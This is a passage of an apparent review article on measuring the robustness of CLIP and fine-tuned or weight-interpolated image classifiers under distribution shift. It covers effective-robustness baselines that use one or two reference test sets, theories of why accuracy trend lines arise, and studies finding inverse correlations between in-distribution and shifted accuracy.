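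In *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to make a trained CLIP model forget the kinds of images in DomainNet, a collection of sketches, paintings, clip art and other styles. They trained it to encode DomainNet images as indistinguishable from random noise, while also training it on ordinary captioned images to preserve its other abilities. Its accuracy on DomainNet's sketches fell from 57.9% to 45.5%. They report that existing robust fine-tuning methods did significantly worse when starting from this model, and they class WiSE-FT as a method that relies on the original weights.

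This is weak evidence about unseen domains, because the procedure damaged the model in general and didn't remove sketches cleanly. Average accuracy over 33 other datasets fell from 51.1% to 45.5%, so any method would have had a worse starting point. Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell only from 32.3% to 30.7%, and a loss half as large occurred when Son and colleagues trained on the captioned images without the forgetting step. Training from scratch on filtered data, as in the 2024 study, takes much more compute but gives a clearer answer.

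### Does the source of the accuracy matter?

A defender of interpolation can reply that users want accurate models and needn't care where the accuracy comes from. Someone sorting a museum's drawings is better off with a model that learned from 16 million renditions than with one that learned from 5,000. Interpolation is useful if it preserves knowledge that fine-tuning would otherwise damage. Knowing what the model saw in pretraining doesn't change its measured accuracies or τ.

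The definition of ρ also supports the defender's position. Nguyen and colleagues, who share Wortsman and colleagues' doubts about the term "in-distribution", define robustness by the difference in accuracy between two related test sets, whatever the training data contained. By that definition, a model that handles sketches because it learned from sketches is robust to the shift from photographs to sketches.

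The reply works best for comparing an interpolated model with the fine-tuned model it came from. Both start from the same pretrained weights, so they had the same exposure to drawings in pretraining, and contamination can't favour one over the other. The difference between them is due to interpolation, even if interpolation works by restoring knowledge from pretraining.

Effective robustness works less well as a measure when someone compares CLIP with ImageNet models and credits the whole difference to a better way of learning. On renditions, much of that difference comes from what the training data covered. One attempt to correct for this uses a baseline that also accounts for accuracy on the pretraining data.

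The source of the accuracy matters most when the shifted test sets stand in for conditions that nobody has anticipated. If a model scores well on ImageNet-R because its pretraining data included millions of drawings from the web, but the data included few images from a new type of hospital scanner, the score is little evidence of how well the model will handle those scans. The same applies to the gain from interpolation. The gains on satellite and wildlife images, where zero-shot accuracy is poor, show that interpolation doesn't need a zero-shot model that is already good at the task. But poor zero-shot accuracy doesn't prove that such images were missing from the pretraining data, and outsiders can't check because CLIP's dataset is private.

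## Do the gains survive a baseline that also counts accuracy on pretraining data?

Some of the gains survive. When the baseline counts accuracy on web images as well as on ImageNet, zero-shot models lose nearly all of their ρ, and interpolated models' lead over fine-tuned ones shrinks by more than half. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) report these results in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*. Carlini and a co-author, Ludwig Schmidt, had helped define effective robustness in 2020, and Schmidt also co-wrote the studies by Fang, Nguyen and their colleagues.

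### Changing the reference set reverses the ranking

Shi and colleagues compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, a set of captioned Flickr images, and used ImageNetV2 as the shifted test set. With ImageNet as the reference test set, the YFCC models' trend line lies above the ImageNet models' line except at very low accuracies, so the YFCC models look more robust. When held-out YFCC images replace ImageNet as the reference, the models and their ImageNetV2 accuracies stay the same, but the ImageNet models' line is mostly the higher one.

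The likely cause is that models tend to do best on images like the ones they trained on. A model tested on a reference set from another source therefore has a low reference accuracy, which lowers its predicted shifted accuracy and raises ρ.

The two invented lines from the previous section (w = 1 for both, with b = −0.6 for ImageNet models and b = −0.1 for web models) illustrate this. Suppose also that, on the logit scale, ImageNet models score half a unit lower on a web test set than on ImageNet, and web models score half a unit higher.

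| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Web accuracy | Shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, trained on ImageNet | 60.0% | 47.6% | 45.2% |
| B, trained on web images | 60.0% | 71.2% | 57.6% |
| C, trained on ImageNet | 71.2% | 60.0% | 57.6% |
| D, trained on web images | 47.6% | 60.0% | 45.2% |

The web model is 12.4 points ahead under the shift when we compare A and B, which have the same ImageNet accuracy, but the ImageNet model is 12.4 points ahead when we compare C and D, which have the same web accuracy. Both comparisons are correct, but they support opposite conclusions about which training source produces more robust models.

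Shi and colleagues found the same reversal without any web-trained models. They compared models trained on CIFAR-10 with models trained on ImageNet, using CIFAR-10.2, another re-creation of CIFAR-10, as the shifted test set. The ImageNet models looked more robust when CIFAR-10 was the reference and less robust when ImageNet was. The ranking doesn't always reverse. On ImageNet-R, the two kinds of model become about equally robust when the reference changes from ImageNet to YFCC.

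### A baseline with two reference accuracies

Their remedy is to predict shifted accuracy from both reference accuracies at once. If x is a model's accuracy on the first reference test set and y its accuracy on the second, the two-test-set baseline is

β(x, y) = expit(w_x·logit(x) + w_y·logit(y) + b)

Least squares fits w_x, w_y and b. On the logit scale this baseline is a plane instead of a line, and ρ is still shifted accuracy minus the prediction. Shi and colleagues call this ρ "multi-ID effective robustness". In the invented example, a plane with w_x = w_y = 0.5 and b = −0.35 predicts all four shifted accuracies exactly, so every model has ρ = 0.

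The hardest part in practice is building a second reference test set, because web images come with captions instead of class labels. Shi and colleagues searched for ImageNet class names in the photographers' tags for YFCC and in the whole caption for LAION, and kept an image only if its text matched exactly one class. For each class with at least 100 such images, they set aside 50 for testing and removed them from the training data. This gave 22,550 YFCC test images in 451 classes and 20,400 LAION test images in 408 classes. They calculated all accuracies on the classes shared by the test sets being compared.

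No one checked these labels by hand. A caption can name something that isn't in the picture, which lowers every model's score, but perhaps not equally. A CLIP model trained on LAION has learned how LAION's captions relate to its images, including how they mislead, so part of its advantage on the LAION test set may come from the captions and not the images.

To fit the plane, they needed models with many combinations of the two accuracies. They trained ResNet classifiers on ImageNet, CLIP models with ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 image encoders on YFCC or on 15 million images from LAION, and others on mixtures of ImageNet and one web source. They also trained on random subsets as small as 5% of the data and added three vision transformers trained on ImageNet. They discarded CLIP models below 5% accuracy on ImageNet. The YFCC comparison has 103 models and the LAION comparison has 107, with more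 than half of each trained on mixtures.

### What happens to the zero-shot models?

The next table gives mean ρ over four shifted test sets: ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet. Shi and colleagues left out ImageNet-A because of its unusual trend.

| Comparison | Models | ρ, ImageNet as only reference | ρ, two reference sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet and YFCC | ImageNet | −1.57 | 0.07 |
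| ImageNet and YFCC | YFCC | 2.59 | 0.77 |
| ImageNet and LAION | ImageNet | −5.05 | −0.02 |
| ImageNet and LAION | LAION | 5.96 | 0.00 |

The ImageNet models have a negative ρ under the one-test-set baseline because Shi and colleagues fitted even that baseline to all the models in the comparison, including the web-trained and mixed ones. Taori and colleagues had fitted theirs only to ordinary ImageNet models, which would put those models' ρ near zero. The LAION models' 5.96 is therefore not comparable with values from the earlier papers. The gap in ρ between the web-trained models and the ImageNet models is more informative. When the baseline also counts accuracy on pretraining data, that gap falls from 11.0 points to almost nothing for LAION and from 4.2 to 0.7 for YFCC.

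The pooled fit also explains why R² is sometimes very low when ImageNet accuracy is the only predictor. In the LAION comparison, ImageNet accuracy alone gives an R² of 0.216 on ImageNet-R and 0.281 on ImageNet-Sketch. Adding LAION accuracy raises these to 0.982 and 0.937. The initial values are low because one line is fitted to two groups that follow very different lines, not because ImageNet accuracy is a poor predictor within each group. On ImageNetV2, where the groups were already close, R² rises only from 0.992 to 0.999.

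Models can still vary widely in ρ when their mean is near zero. On ObjectNet, the ImageNet models' values of ρ have a standard deviation of about 4 points under either baseline, so the second test set explains little of the variation among them.

### Does any extra predictor improve the fit?

Adding a predictor to a least-squares regression never lowers R² and nearly always raises it, even if the predictor is useless. But with 107 models, a useless predictor would raise an R² of 0.216 by less than 0.01 on average, so this effect can't explain the rise to 0.982.

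A stronger check is to predict the accuracy of models that weren't used in the fit. Shi and colleagues did this with CLIP models from the public collection OpenCLIP, and measured the mean absolute error, which is the average gap between predicted and actual shifted accuracy. For models trained on LAION, the error fell from 22.59 points with one reference set to 2.63 with two. For those trained on YFCC, it fell from 5.98 to 1.77. The LAION result is impressive because these models are vision transformers trained on 400 million images, while the CLIP models in the fit are ResNets trained on at most 15 million. But the LAION models have almost identical results, so they amount to little more than one test case.

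The improvement isn't uniform. For another group's CLIP models trained on YFCC, the mean error fell from 5.57 to 2.09 points, but on ImageNet-Sketch it rose from 1.49 to 4.16. The plane still underestimates the downloaded LAION models by 7.5 points on ImageNet-R, compared with 39.8 points when the prediction uses ImageNet accuracy alone.

Models trained on mixtures provide another check on the plane. Two parallel lines always lie in a common plane, so if ImageNet models follow one line and LAION models follow a roughly parallel one, some plane will pass close to both, whatever the reason they differ. A good fit to those two groups is therefore weak evidence, whereas models trained on mixtures could have fallen far from the plane. When Shi and colleagues fitted the plane without the mixture models, its mean error on the ImageNet–LAION mixtures ranged from 0.54 points on ImageNetV2 to 2.91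 on ObjectNet. Including them lowered the ObjectNet error to 1.47 but made less difference elsewhere. The plane does seem to describe models between the two sources, but it doesn't explain why the sources differ.

### Why matching ImageNet accuracy no longer settles the comparison

When an interpolated model and a fine-tuned model have the same ImageNet accuracy, a baseline β based only on ImageNet cancels out of the difference in their effective robustness. It may not cancel if β also depends on accuracy on pretraining data, because the two models can differ there. Fine-tuning on ImageNet tends to lower accuracy on web images, and averaging in the zero-shot weights should restore some of it. The baseline, which is now a plane, then predicts higher accuracy under distribution shift for the interpolated model than for the fine-tuned one.

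Suppose, using the invented plane again, that both models score 70% on ImageNet, but the fine-tuned model scores 60% on web images and the interpolated model scores 68%. The plane predicts accuracy under the shift of 56.9% for the fine-tuned model and 61.1% for the interpolated one, a difference of 4.2 points. If the interpolated model is actually six points more accurate under the shift, its ρ is only 1.8 points higher.

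Choosing α to match the fine-tuned model's accuracy on ImageNet therefore no longer makes the comparison independent of the baseline. That would require matching accuracy on both reference sets, which a single coefficient usually can't do.

### How much of the interpolation gain is left?

Shi and colleagues fine-tuned their own YFCC and LAION models on ImageNet for 50,000 steps, using learning rates of 3·10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴. They then interpolated with α = 0.5. They did not use any of these models to fit the baselines. The last column of the table is the difference in mean ρ between the interpolated and fine-tuned models.

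| Pretraining data | Baseline | ρ, fine-tuned | ρ, interpolated | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION | ImageNet only | −1.29 | 8.29 | 9.58 |
| LAION | Two reference sets | 2.01 | 4.68 | 2.67 |
| YFCC | ImageNet only | −0.99 | 3.30 | 4.29 |
| YFCC | Two reference sets | −0.25 | 1.63 | 1.88 |

Adding the second reference set removes 72% of the interpolated models' advantage for LAION and 56% for YFCC. In the LAION models, about half of the reduction comes from a lower ρ for the interpolated models and half from a higher ρ for the fine-tuned ones. The fine-tuned models' ρ rises because the plane accounts for their low accuracy on web images and therefore predicts lower accuracy for them under distribution shift.

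For LAION, adding the second reference set raises the interpolated models' predicted lead over the fine-tuned ones by 6.9 points.

The advantage remains positive on every shifted test set, but its size varies a lot:

| Shifted test set | LAION, ImageNet only | LAION, two sets | YFCC, ImageNet only | YFCC, two sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 1.84 | 0.30 | 1.81 | 0.28 |
| ImageNet-R | 17.53 | 5.13 | 6.54 | 3.58 |
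| ImageNet-Sketch | 13.37 | 2.71 | 3.27 | 1.25 |
| ObjectNet | 5.59 | 2.57 | 5.54 | 2.43 |

On ImageNetV2, the 0.3-point difference is well within the variation among the fine-tuned or interpolated models. The advantage is clearest on ImageNet-R, and on ObjectNet it is about the same for both pretraining sources. The comparison does not include ImageNet-A, which contributed most to the gain in the original CLIP experiment.

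The individual values of ρ are harder to interpret than the differences between them. On ImageNet-Sketch, ordinary fine-tuning of the LAION models gives ρ = 7.50 with the two-test-set baseline, up from 3.47 with ImageNet alone. Fine-tuning isn't known for producing robustness to sketches, so the plane probably predicts too low an accuracy for models trained first on web images and then on ImageNet. If so, this error also accounts for much of the interpolated models' ρ of 10.21 on that set. On ImageNet-R, the interpolated LAION models have ρ = 7.40, but the downloaded OpenCLIP models have 7.49 without interpolation.

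The evidence also covers fewer settings than the size of the table suggests. Shi and colleagues tested only one value of α. The lower of their learning rates was Wortsman and colleagues' default, so here too, fine-tuning at an even lower rate might have left less for interpolation to recover.

### Which baseline suits an interpolated model?

The two-test-set method needs a reference test set for each training source. The original CLIP's training data are private, so outsiders can't build the matching test set. The main WiSE-FT result therefore has no two-test-set ρ as Shi and colleagues define it. A LAION test set could stand in, but any mismatch with CLIP's data would bring back some of the problem that the second test set was meant to solve.

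Shi and colleagues also say that it is unclear how to define the training distribution of a model whose weights come from averaging, and they draw no definite conclusion about WiSE-FT. The plane may not apply to an interpolated model, even though the two reference sets seem to cover its sources of training data (web images for both parents, and also ImageNet for one). The mixed models in the fit saw both kinds of image throughout training. No fitted model was pretrained and then fine-tuned, and none came from averaging two networks. Interpolation may also produce combinations of high ImageNet and web accuracy that no fitted model reached, in which case β is an extrapolation.

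The plane seems to be only a modest improvement for the fine-tuned models. The mean absolute error falls from 3.57 to 3.27 points for LAION and from 2.44 to 2.23 for YFCC, a much smaller change than for the zero-shot models.

The small scale of the fitted models is another reason for doubt. In the study by Fang and colleagues, a CLIP model trained on all of YFCC-15M reached only 37.9% on ImageNet, while the model in the main WiSE-FT experiment reached 86.8%. The OpenCLIP results show that the plane can extend to a stronger zero-shot model on some test sets, but they don't show that it holds for models near 87% on ImageNet.

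There is also a case for keeping the old baseline when comparing an interpolated model with its fine-tuned parent, since both descend from the same pretraining and fine-tuning data. Shi and colleagues designed their measure for models with different training data and don't intend it to replace the usual one for other comparisons. When they ranked models from a single source by ρ, the two baselines often agreed, but for the 14 LAION models their rankings were negatively correlated on ImageNetV2 (−0.49) and ImageNet-Sketch (−0.27). The single-set baseline in that comparison used LAION, so the results don't directly test the choice for interpolated models, but they show that adding a second reference set can change the order of closely related models.

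### Does the second test set control for too much?

If training on varied web images teaches a model to cope with unfamiliar pictures, it will also raise the model's accuracy on a web test set. A baseline that holds web accuracy fixed would then remove this real benefit along with the advantage of being tested on data similar to the training data. Statisticians call this over-control. Another example is adjusting for the weight people lost on a diet when testing whether the diet prevents heart disease.

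In the invented example, the web models' lead over ImageNet models with the same ImageNet accuracy might be an artefact of choosing ImageNet as the reference, or it might be a real ability that web data provide. The regression can't show which, because each of the four models would have the same accuracies in either case, and the plane would give them all ρ = 0.

This worry is most serious for drawings. If the caption search picked up renditions in proportion to their share of LAION (8 to 14%), the LAION test set would contain 1,600 to 2,800 of them. Shi and colleagues assume that their reference sets are closer to each other than to shifted sets such as ImageNet-Sketch, which is doubtful for LAION. They acknowledge that the shifted test sets may be less of a shift for models pretrained on large web datasets. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch also account for about three quarters of the LAION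 models' original ρ, so the largest corrections fall on the test sets where over-control is most plausible.

The LAION test set contains too few renditions for them to directly explain all of why accuracy on it predicts accuracy on renditions. The CLIP model that Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained on natural images alone lost about 19 points on renditions and almost nothing on photographs. On a LAION test set with so few renditions, such a loss would lower overall accuracy by only about 1.5 to 2.6 points.

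So LAION accuracy probably serves mainly as a marker of the training source. A model that does much better on LAION than its ImageNet accuracy suggests has usually trained on LAION, and has therefore usually seen drawings. But the model trained only on natural images should keep most of its advantage on LAION's photographs without being good at drawings, so the plane would overpredict its accuracy on ImageNet-R and give it a clearly negative ρ there. Running this test on the released model would show whether the second accuracy measures a general ability or mostly identifies the training source. A related test would rebuild the LAION reference set from photographs only and check whether ordinary LAION models regain their ρ on drawings.

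Over-control is a weaker objection on ImageNetV2. Nguyen and colleagues found a single trend there for all six web sources, which suggests that the sources share a disadvantage on the ImageNet reference set. On ObjectNet, either over-control or a shared disadvantage is a possible explanation.

The choice of baseline also depends on the question. The two-test-set baseline tries to account for what a model learned from its pretraining data, so it suits the question of whether CLIP generalises beyond those data better than other models do. It doesn't suit the question of whether web pretraining helps under a shift, because the effects of that pretraining shouldn't be subtracted there. For interpolation, the remaining 2.67 and 1.88 points are the part of the advantage that the models' accuracy on web images doesn't predict. They don't measure the method's whole benefit, because interpolation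 is largely a way of keeping what the model learned in pretraining.

### How have later studies responded?

Several later studies have kept ImageNet as the only reference. In *Interpreting CLIP*, Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023) accept that no model stands out when YFCC is added as a reference, so they restrict their analysis to shifts measured from ImageNet. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) reports that CLIP models have higher effective robustness than standard ImageNet models on natural shifts. *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (2024) cites the two-test-set paper but still predicts from one reference accuracy. Its mean values are all negative, which it attributes to fine-tuning datasets that lack some of the classes in the test sets.

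Crabbé and colleagues found that in many zero-shot CLIP models, a few components of the image network's output are far larger than the rest. They measured this with kurtosis, a statistic that rises when a few values are extreme, and it closely follows one-test-set ρ as the weights move from the zero-shot model to the fine-tuned one. Models trained only on ImageNet, including CLIP models trained on its captions, lack these large components. So ρ tracks a real difference between the networks. But the large components may be just another sign of web pretraining, so they don't show which baseline is right.

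In *LCA-on-the-Line*, Shi, Gare and colleagues (2024), a separate group despite the shared surname, object that using several reference test sets requires several evaluation runs. They propose a predictor that uses only ImageNet images and measures how bad a model's mistakes are. Calling a cat a dog is a smaller error than calling it a car, because cats and dogs are closer in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. A model's LCA distance is the average distance over all its mistakes, named after the lowest common ancestor of the right and wrong classes in that hierarchy.

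They tested 75 models, 36 trained on ImageNet labels and 39 trained with captions or other text. The table gives R², the share of the variation in accuracy under distribution shift that each predictor explains across both groups.

| Measured on ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.962 | 0.075 | 0.020 | 0.009 | 0.273 |
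| LCA distance | 0.339 | 0.816 | 0.779 | 0.704 | 0.915 |

LCA distance does much better on every set except ImageNetV2, where it does much worse. The two-test-set baseline reached higher R² on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, but with different models and on a different scale. LCA distance is practical because it doesn't require knowing the training data, so anyone could calculate it for the original CLIP and its interpolated versions. But it still has the problem of over-control. If web pretraining makes a model's mistakes milder, a baseline built on LCA distance would also subtract part of the benefit of that pretraining.

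## Why should there be a trend line, and what if there is none?

Every version of ρ assumes that we can predict an ordinary model's shifted accuracy from its accuracy on one or more reference test sets. The prediction works very well on many datasets but fails on some. On others, it works for the shifted test set as a whole but fails on a large part of it.

### How widely does the line hold?

Older theory gave little reason to expect a line. It limits the gap between shifted and reference accuracy based on the distance between the two kinds of data. When that distance is large, the limit allows models with the same reference accuracy to differ widely under the shift. Miller and colleagues found much more regular behaviour. The table gives some of their fits on probit axes.

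| Reference data | Shifted data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a re-creation | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes with images from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Later images, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Rendered objects, pose estimation | Changed lighting and texture | 39 | 0.975 |

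Changing a model's size, regularisation or training length moved it along the line. Miller and colleagues conjecture that any model trained in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10 will score within one point of the fitted curve on CIFAR-10.1.

They also list exceptions, such as Camelyon17, where the task is to detect tumours in microscope images of tissue and the shifted images come from a hospital absent from the training data. At the new hospital, models with 95% reference accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95%. Averaging each model's accuracy over ten training runs did not eliminate the spread. Strong data augmentation reduced it, but pretraining on ImageNet did not make shifted accuracy more predictable. Some artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10 also gave poor fits, as did a version of the iWildCam wildlife task with a different split between training and test images.

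On CIFAR-10.2 and the satellite images, models pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned followed the same line as models trained from scratch, but on iWildCam they followed a separate line. Miller and colleagues suggest, without having tested it, that ImageNet's varied camera angles help with photographs from unfamiliar wildlife cameras, whereas satellite images are always taken from directly above. On iWildCam, even the weight decay used in fine-tuning (a penalty on large weights) seemed to affect the trend, so models with the same pretraining and fine-tuning data can differ in ρ because of a training setting.

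### Why would ordinary models fall on a line?

The simplest account of the trend line appears in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018). It assumes that every test set mixes easy and hard images, and that the new set has a larger share of hard ones. If accuracy on the hard images is a linear function of accuracy on the easy ones, then accuracy on any mixture is too, and the models' accuracies on the two test sets lie on a line. The paper offers this as an illustration, not as the true explanation. The account also assumes much of what it is meant to explain, since it takes for granted that models which do better on easy images do better on hard ones.

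*Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (Mania and Sra, 2020) starts from the observation that stronger models mostly get right what weaker models get right, and some more. If two models made their mistakes independently, the weaker one would often be right where the stronger one was wrong. Among 66 ImageNet models, this happened on fewer than 9% of images for every pair, and on fewer than 5% for about three quarters of the pairs.

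We can follow their argument with three models, A, B and C, that score 60%, 70% and 80% on the reference set.

1. Suppose for simplicity that each model gets right everything the weaker ones do. The images then fall into four groups: 60% that all three get right, 10% that only B and C get right, 10% that only C gets right, and 20% that all three get wrong.
2. B's lead over A comes entirely from the second group, and C's lead over B from the third.
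3. A shift changes the size of the groups. If it changes the second and third groups by the same factor, B stays midway between A and C, and the three points lie on a line.
4. If the factors differ, B leaves the line by half the difference between the new group sizes.

A line therefore also requires the shift to affect these groups alike. Mania and Sra checked this for every set of three models on ImageNet and ImageNetV2. Each group's share changed by a factor between 0.69 and 1.38, apart from an allowance of under one percentage point. In the worst case, the two groups of 10% would become 6.9% and 13.8%, which would put B about 3.5 points off the line. The allowances raise this limit to 5.5 points.

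Neither condition is enough alone. If the models are perfectly ordered but the shift can be anything, A, B and C might score 50%, 90% and 90%, which puts B 20 points off the line. If the shift is as mild as the one to ImageNetV2 but the models make independent mistakes, they might score 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6%, which puts B 16.3 points off.

The account explains why the trend rises and is roughly straight, but not why models fall so close to it. For perfectly ordered models with accuracies from 21% to 83%, the range in the study, the general formula guarantees only that some line passes within about 11 points of every model, but on ImageNetV2, ordinary models are within about one point of the trend. The account also assumes that separately trained networks make similar mistakes, without explaining why they do.

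Miller and colleagues offer a different account, which predicts a very precise line in a much simpler world. There are two classes, and the inputs for each form a round Gaussian cloud in d dimensions, centred at μ for one class and −μ for the other, with spread σ. A linear classifier picks a class according to which side of a plane the input falls on. Let θ be a vector of length one perpendicular to that plane. The shift moves the centre from μ to a·μ + b·Δ, where Δ is a random direction of length one, and changes the spread from σ to c·σ. It follows that

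probit(acc_shift) = (a/c)·probit(acc_ref) + (b/(c·σ))·(θ·Δ)

The first term is a straight line with slope a/c. The second depends on the overlap θ·Δ between the classifier and the direction of the shift. If the classifier was chosen without information about Δ, this overlap is tiny in high dimensions, typically about 0.003 when d is 100,000. All such classifiers therefore fall almost exactly on one line, however well they separate the classes.

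The model may also explain why some artificial corruptions break the trend. It predicts a line if the shift scales the spread of the data by the same factor in every direction. Ordinary Gaussian noise doesn't do this to real images, because their pixels vary much more in some directions than in others. On CIFAR-10, R² was 0.44 with ordinary Gaussian noise and 0.93 with noise that had the same pattern of variation as the images.

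### How does pretraining take a model off the line?

In the Gaussian model, a pretrained classifier need not be independent of Δ, because pretraining data can contain information about the shift. If its overlap with Δ is positive, it lies above the line. Suppose the zero-shot classifier has positive overlap k with Δ, the fine-tuned one has none, and both have length one. Their equal-weight average has overlap k/2 and length at most one, so rescaling it to length one cannot reduce the overlap. The interpolated classifier therefore keeps at least half of the zero-shot model's distance above the line, measured on the probit scale. This matches the pattern observed on most baselines, where the interpolated model's ρ lies between those of the zero-shot and fine-tuned models, although real networks are not linear classifiers of Gaussian data.

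In Mania and Sra's account, pretrained models break the ordering. CLIP learned from other data, so it can be right where a stronger ImageNet model is wrong. It correctly classifies some ImageNet images that every model in Andreassen and colleagues' testbed misclassified, but these make up only 0.4% of the test set.

The difference is much larger under a shift to drawings. Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained a CLIP model on web images and ImageNet, and its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch is about 36 percentage points higher than that of an ordinary ImageNet model with about the same reference accuracy. Since the two models are about equally accurate on ImageNet, the number of images there that only CLIP gets right must be about the same as the number that only the other model gets right. On ImageNet-Sketch, the first number is larger by about 36% of the images. When a shift changes the balance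 this much, there is no reason to expect both models to lie on one line.

### Can higher reference accuracy go with lower shifted accuracy?

The trend line can slope downward whenever a feature improves accuracy on the reference data but reduces it under the shift. For example, if most photographs of one class have the same kind of background, a model can gain reference accuracy by relying on the background, but it will lose accuracy where the backgrounds are swapped. Large studies had reported no downward trends. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) argue in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that these studies missed them because of the models they chose.

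Their main experiment uses Camelyon17. They took ten networks that the dataset's makers had trained from different random seeds and retrained only the final layer of each. Using ten new seeds per network and one to ten epochs of training, they produced 1,000 ordinary classifiers. They also trained 24 times as many with a penalty that pushes classifiers to rely on different features.

When the number of epochs varied, the ordinary classifiers with higher reference accuracy had lower shifted accuracy for nearly every network. This decline is easy to miss because their range of reference accuracy was narrow. The decline is clear among the classifiers trained with the penalty, which covered a wider range. Their shifted accuracy rose with reference accuracy up to a peak and then fell.

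Teney and colleagues then plotted all ten networks together, keeping only the ordinary classifiers trained for ten epochs, and the pattern disappeared. The models formed a vertical band, with similar reference accuracy and very different shifted accuracy, as Wenzel and colleagues had earlier found on this dataset. Taking one checkpoint from each of many networks shows how the networks differ but hides the trade-off within each one.

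They found inverse correlations to varying degrees on four of five other datasets, this time with standard training methods and no diversity penalty. One was waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which the background usually matches the type of bird. The epoch with the best reference accuracy was often a poor choice for the shifted data.

These results are compatible with the lines that Miller and colleagues found, because a trend across models from 20% to 90% accuracy can rise steeply even if the trend within the last few epochs of each training run is downward. But the downward trend is more relevant to someone deciding how far to fine-tune a good model. In the main WiSE-FT experiment, for example, ImageNet accuracy rises while mean shifted accuracy falls as α goes from 0.35 to 0.60. Teney and colleagues point to similar bell-shaped curves in a paper by Ramé and colleagues on recycling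 fine-tuned models.

### Label noise and shortcuts

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, looked for conditions that make the slope negative. They began with coloured images of handwritten digits, where the task was to tell whether a digit is less than five and the colour usually matched the label. They flipped some training labels at random and trained small networks until the networks fitted every training label, including the wrong ones. The shifted test set had correct labels and a weaker link between colour and label. Reference and shifted accuracy rose together when there was little label noise, but with more noise one rose as the other fell.

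They repeated this with FMoW-CS, a set of satellite images in which other researchers had linked the type of site to the region of the world. More than 400 fine-tuned models gave three results:

- With no label noise, the correlation was positive.
- With noise applied at a rate of 50%, and models that fitted all the noisy labels, it was negative.
- With the same noise, but models that stopped short of a perfect fit, it was positive but weaker.

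A shortcut was therefore not enough to reverse the slope in these experiments. Further tests without the shortcut indicated that noise was not enough either.

Their theory suggests why. To memorise a wrong label, a linear classifier must put weight on features that have nothing to do with the task. On the reference data these weights do little harm. Suppose a shift moves the irrelevant features, on average, in the direction that counts against the classifier's answer. Let n be the number of irrelevant features it uses, t and M the smallest and largest weights on them, g the strength of the push against them, s the random variation in the shift, and m the largest score the classifier gives to any input in the class concerned. If m is at most t·g·n, the chance of error on such an input is at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where

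Γ = n·(t·g − m/n)² / (2·s²·M²)

Γ grows with n, so many small weights on irrelevant features can add up to near-certain failure. More data can make this worse, because at a fixed rate of label noise, a larger dataset contains more wrong labels to memorise. In simulations with linear classifiers, adding data always raised reference accuracy, but it lowered shifted accuracy when the labels were noisy.

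Sanyal and colleagues used an extreme noise rate of 50% on the satellite images, and the shortcut in both of their datasets was artificial. Their experiments show that the slope can reverse in realistic networks, but not how often this happens in practice. They also suggest that stopping training before a perfect fit offers some protection.

### Can a rising line hide a falling one?

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for downward trends within test sets whose overall trend is upward. Their method, OODSelect, starts from a large table of which models classify which shifted images correctly. It then searches for a subset of a given size on which shifted accuracy has the lowest possible correlation with reference accuracy. An exact search is infeasible, so the method gives each image a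 weight between 0 and 1, adjusts the weights by gradient descent, and penalises any departure from the chosen size.

With so many images to choose from, such a search could find a negative correlation by chance. To guard against this, Salaudeen and colleagues trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset, used 60% of the models to select images and 20% to tune the method, and measured the correlation on the remaining 20%.

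For each dataset, the table shows the largest subset with a reported correlation of −0.3 or lower. The rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few extreme models can't dominate it. The last column is for a set of the same size, made up of the images that the most models got wrong.

| Shifted test set | Share selected | Correlation, full set | Correlation, selected | Rank correlation, selected | Correlation, hardest images |
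|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 77% | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 | 0.84 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 47% | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 | 0.98 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 41% | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| VLCS (everyday objects) | 30% | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 | −0.23 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 27% | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 | 0.92 |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife) | 25% | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 | −0.22 |
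| PACS (sketches) | 6% | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.35 | 0.19 |

These values come from the paper's appendix. Its main text gives −0.60 for the X-rays. Random subsets of the same sizes had correlations close to those of the full sets.

The hardest images serve as a control because the method might only be collecting images that are blurred, mislabelled or impossible to classify. An image that every model gets wrong lowers all their scores equally, so a reversal requires images that weaker models get right more often than stronger ones do. In most datasets, small sets of the hardest images had a correlation near zero, while selected sets of the same size often had correlations below −0.8.

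The control works less well at the sizes in the table. For VLCS and Terra Incognita, the selected and the hardest images differ by little more than the standard errors of 0.15 to 0.18. Salaudeen and colleagues report that rank correlation leaves their conclusions unchanged. That is true for the X-rays, but the rank correlation is positive for hospital 5 and PACS, so the reversal there depends on a few extreme models. The best evidence comes from the X-rays and the comments. A smaller X-ray subset, 42% of the images, has a correlation of −0.99 by either measure. The reversal also persisted, though more weakly, when the models used for selection and those used for testing came from different architecture families.

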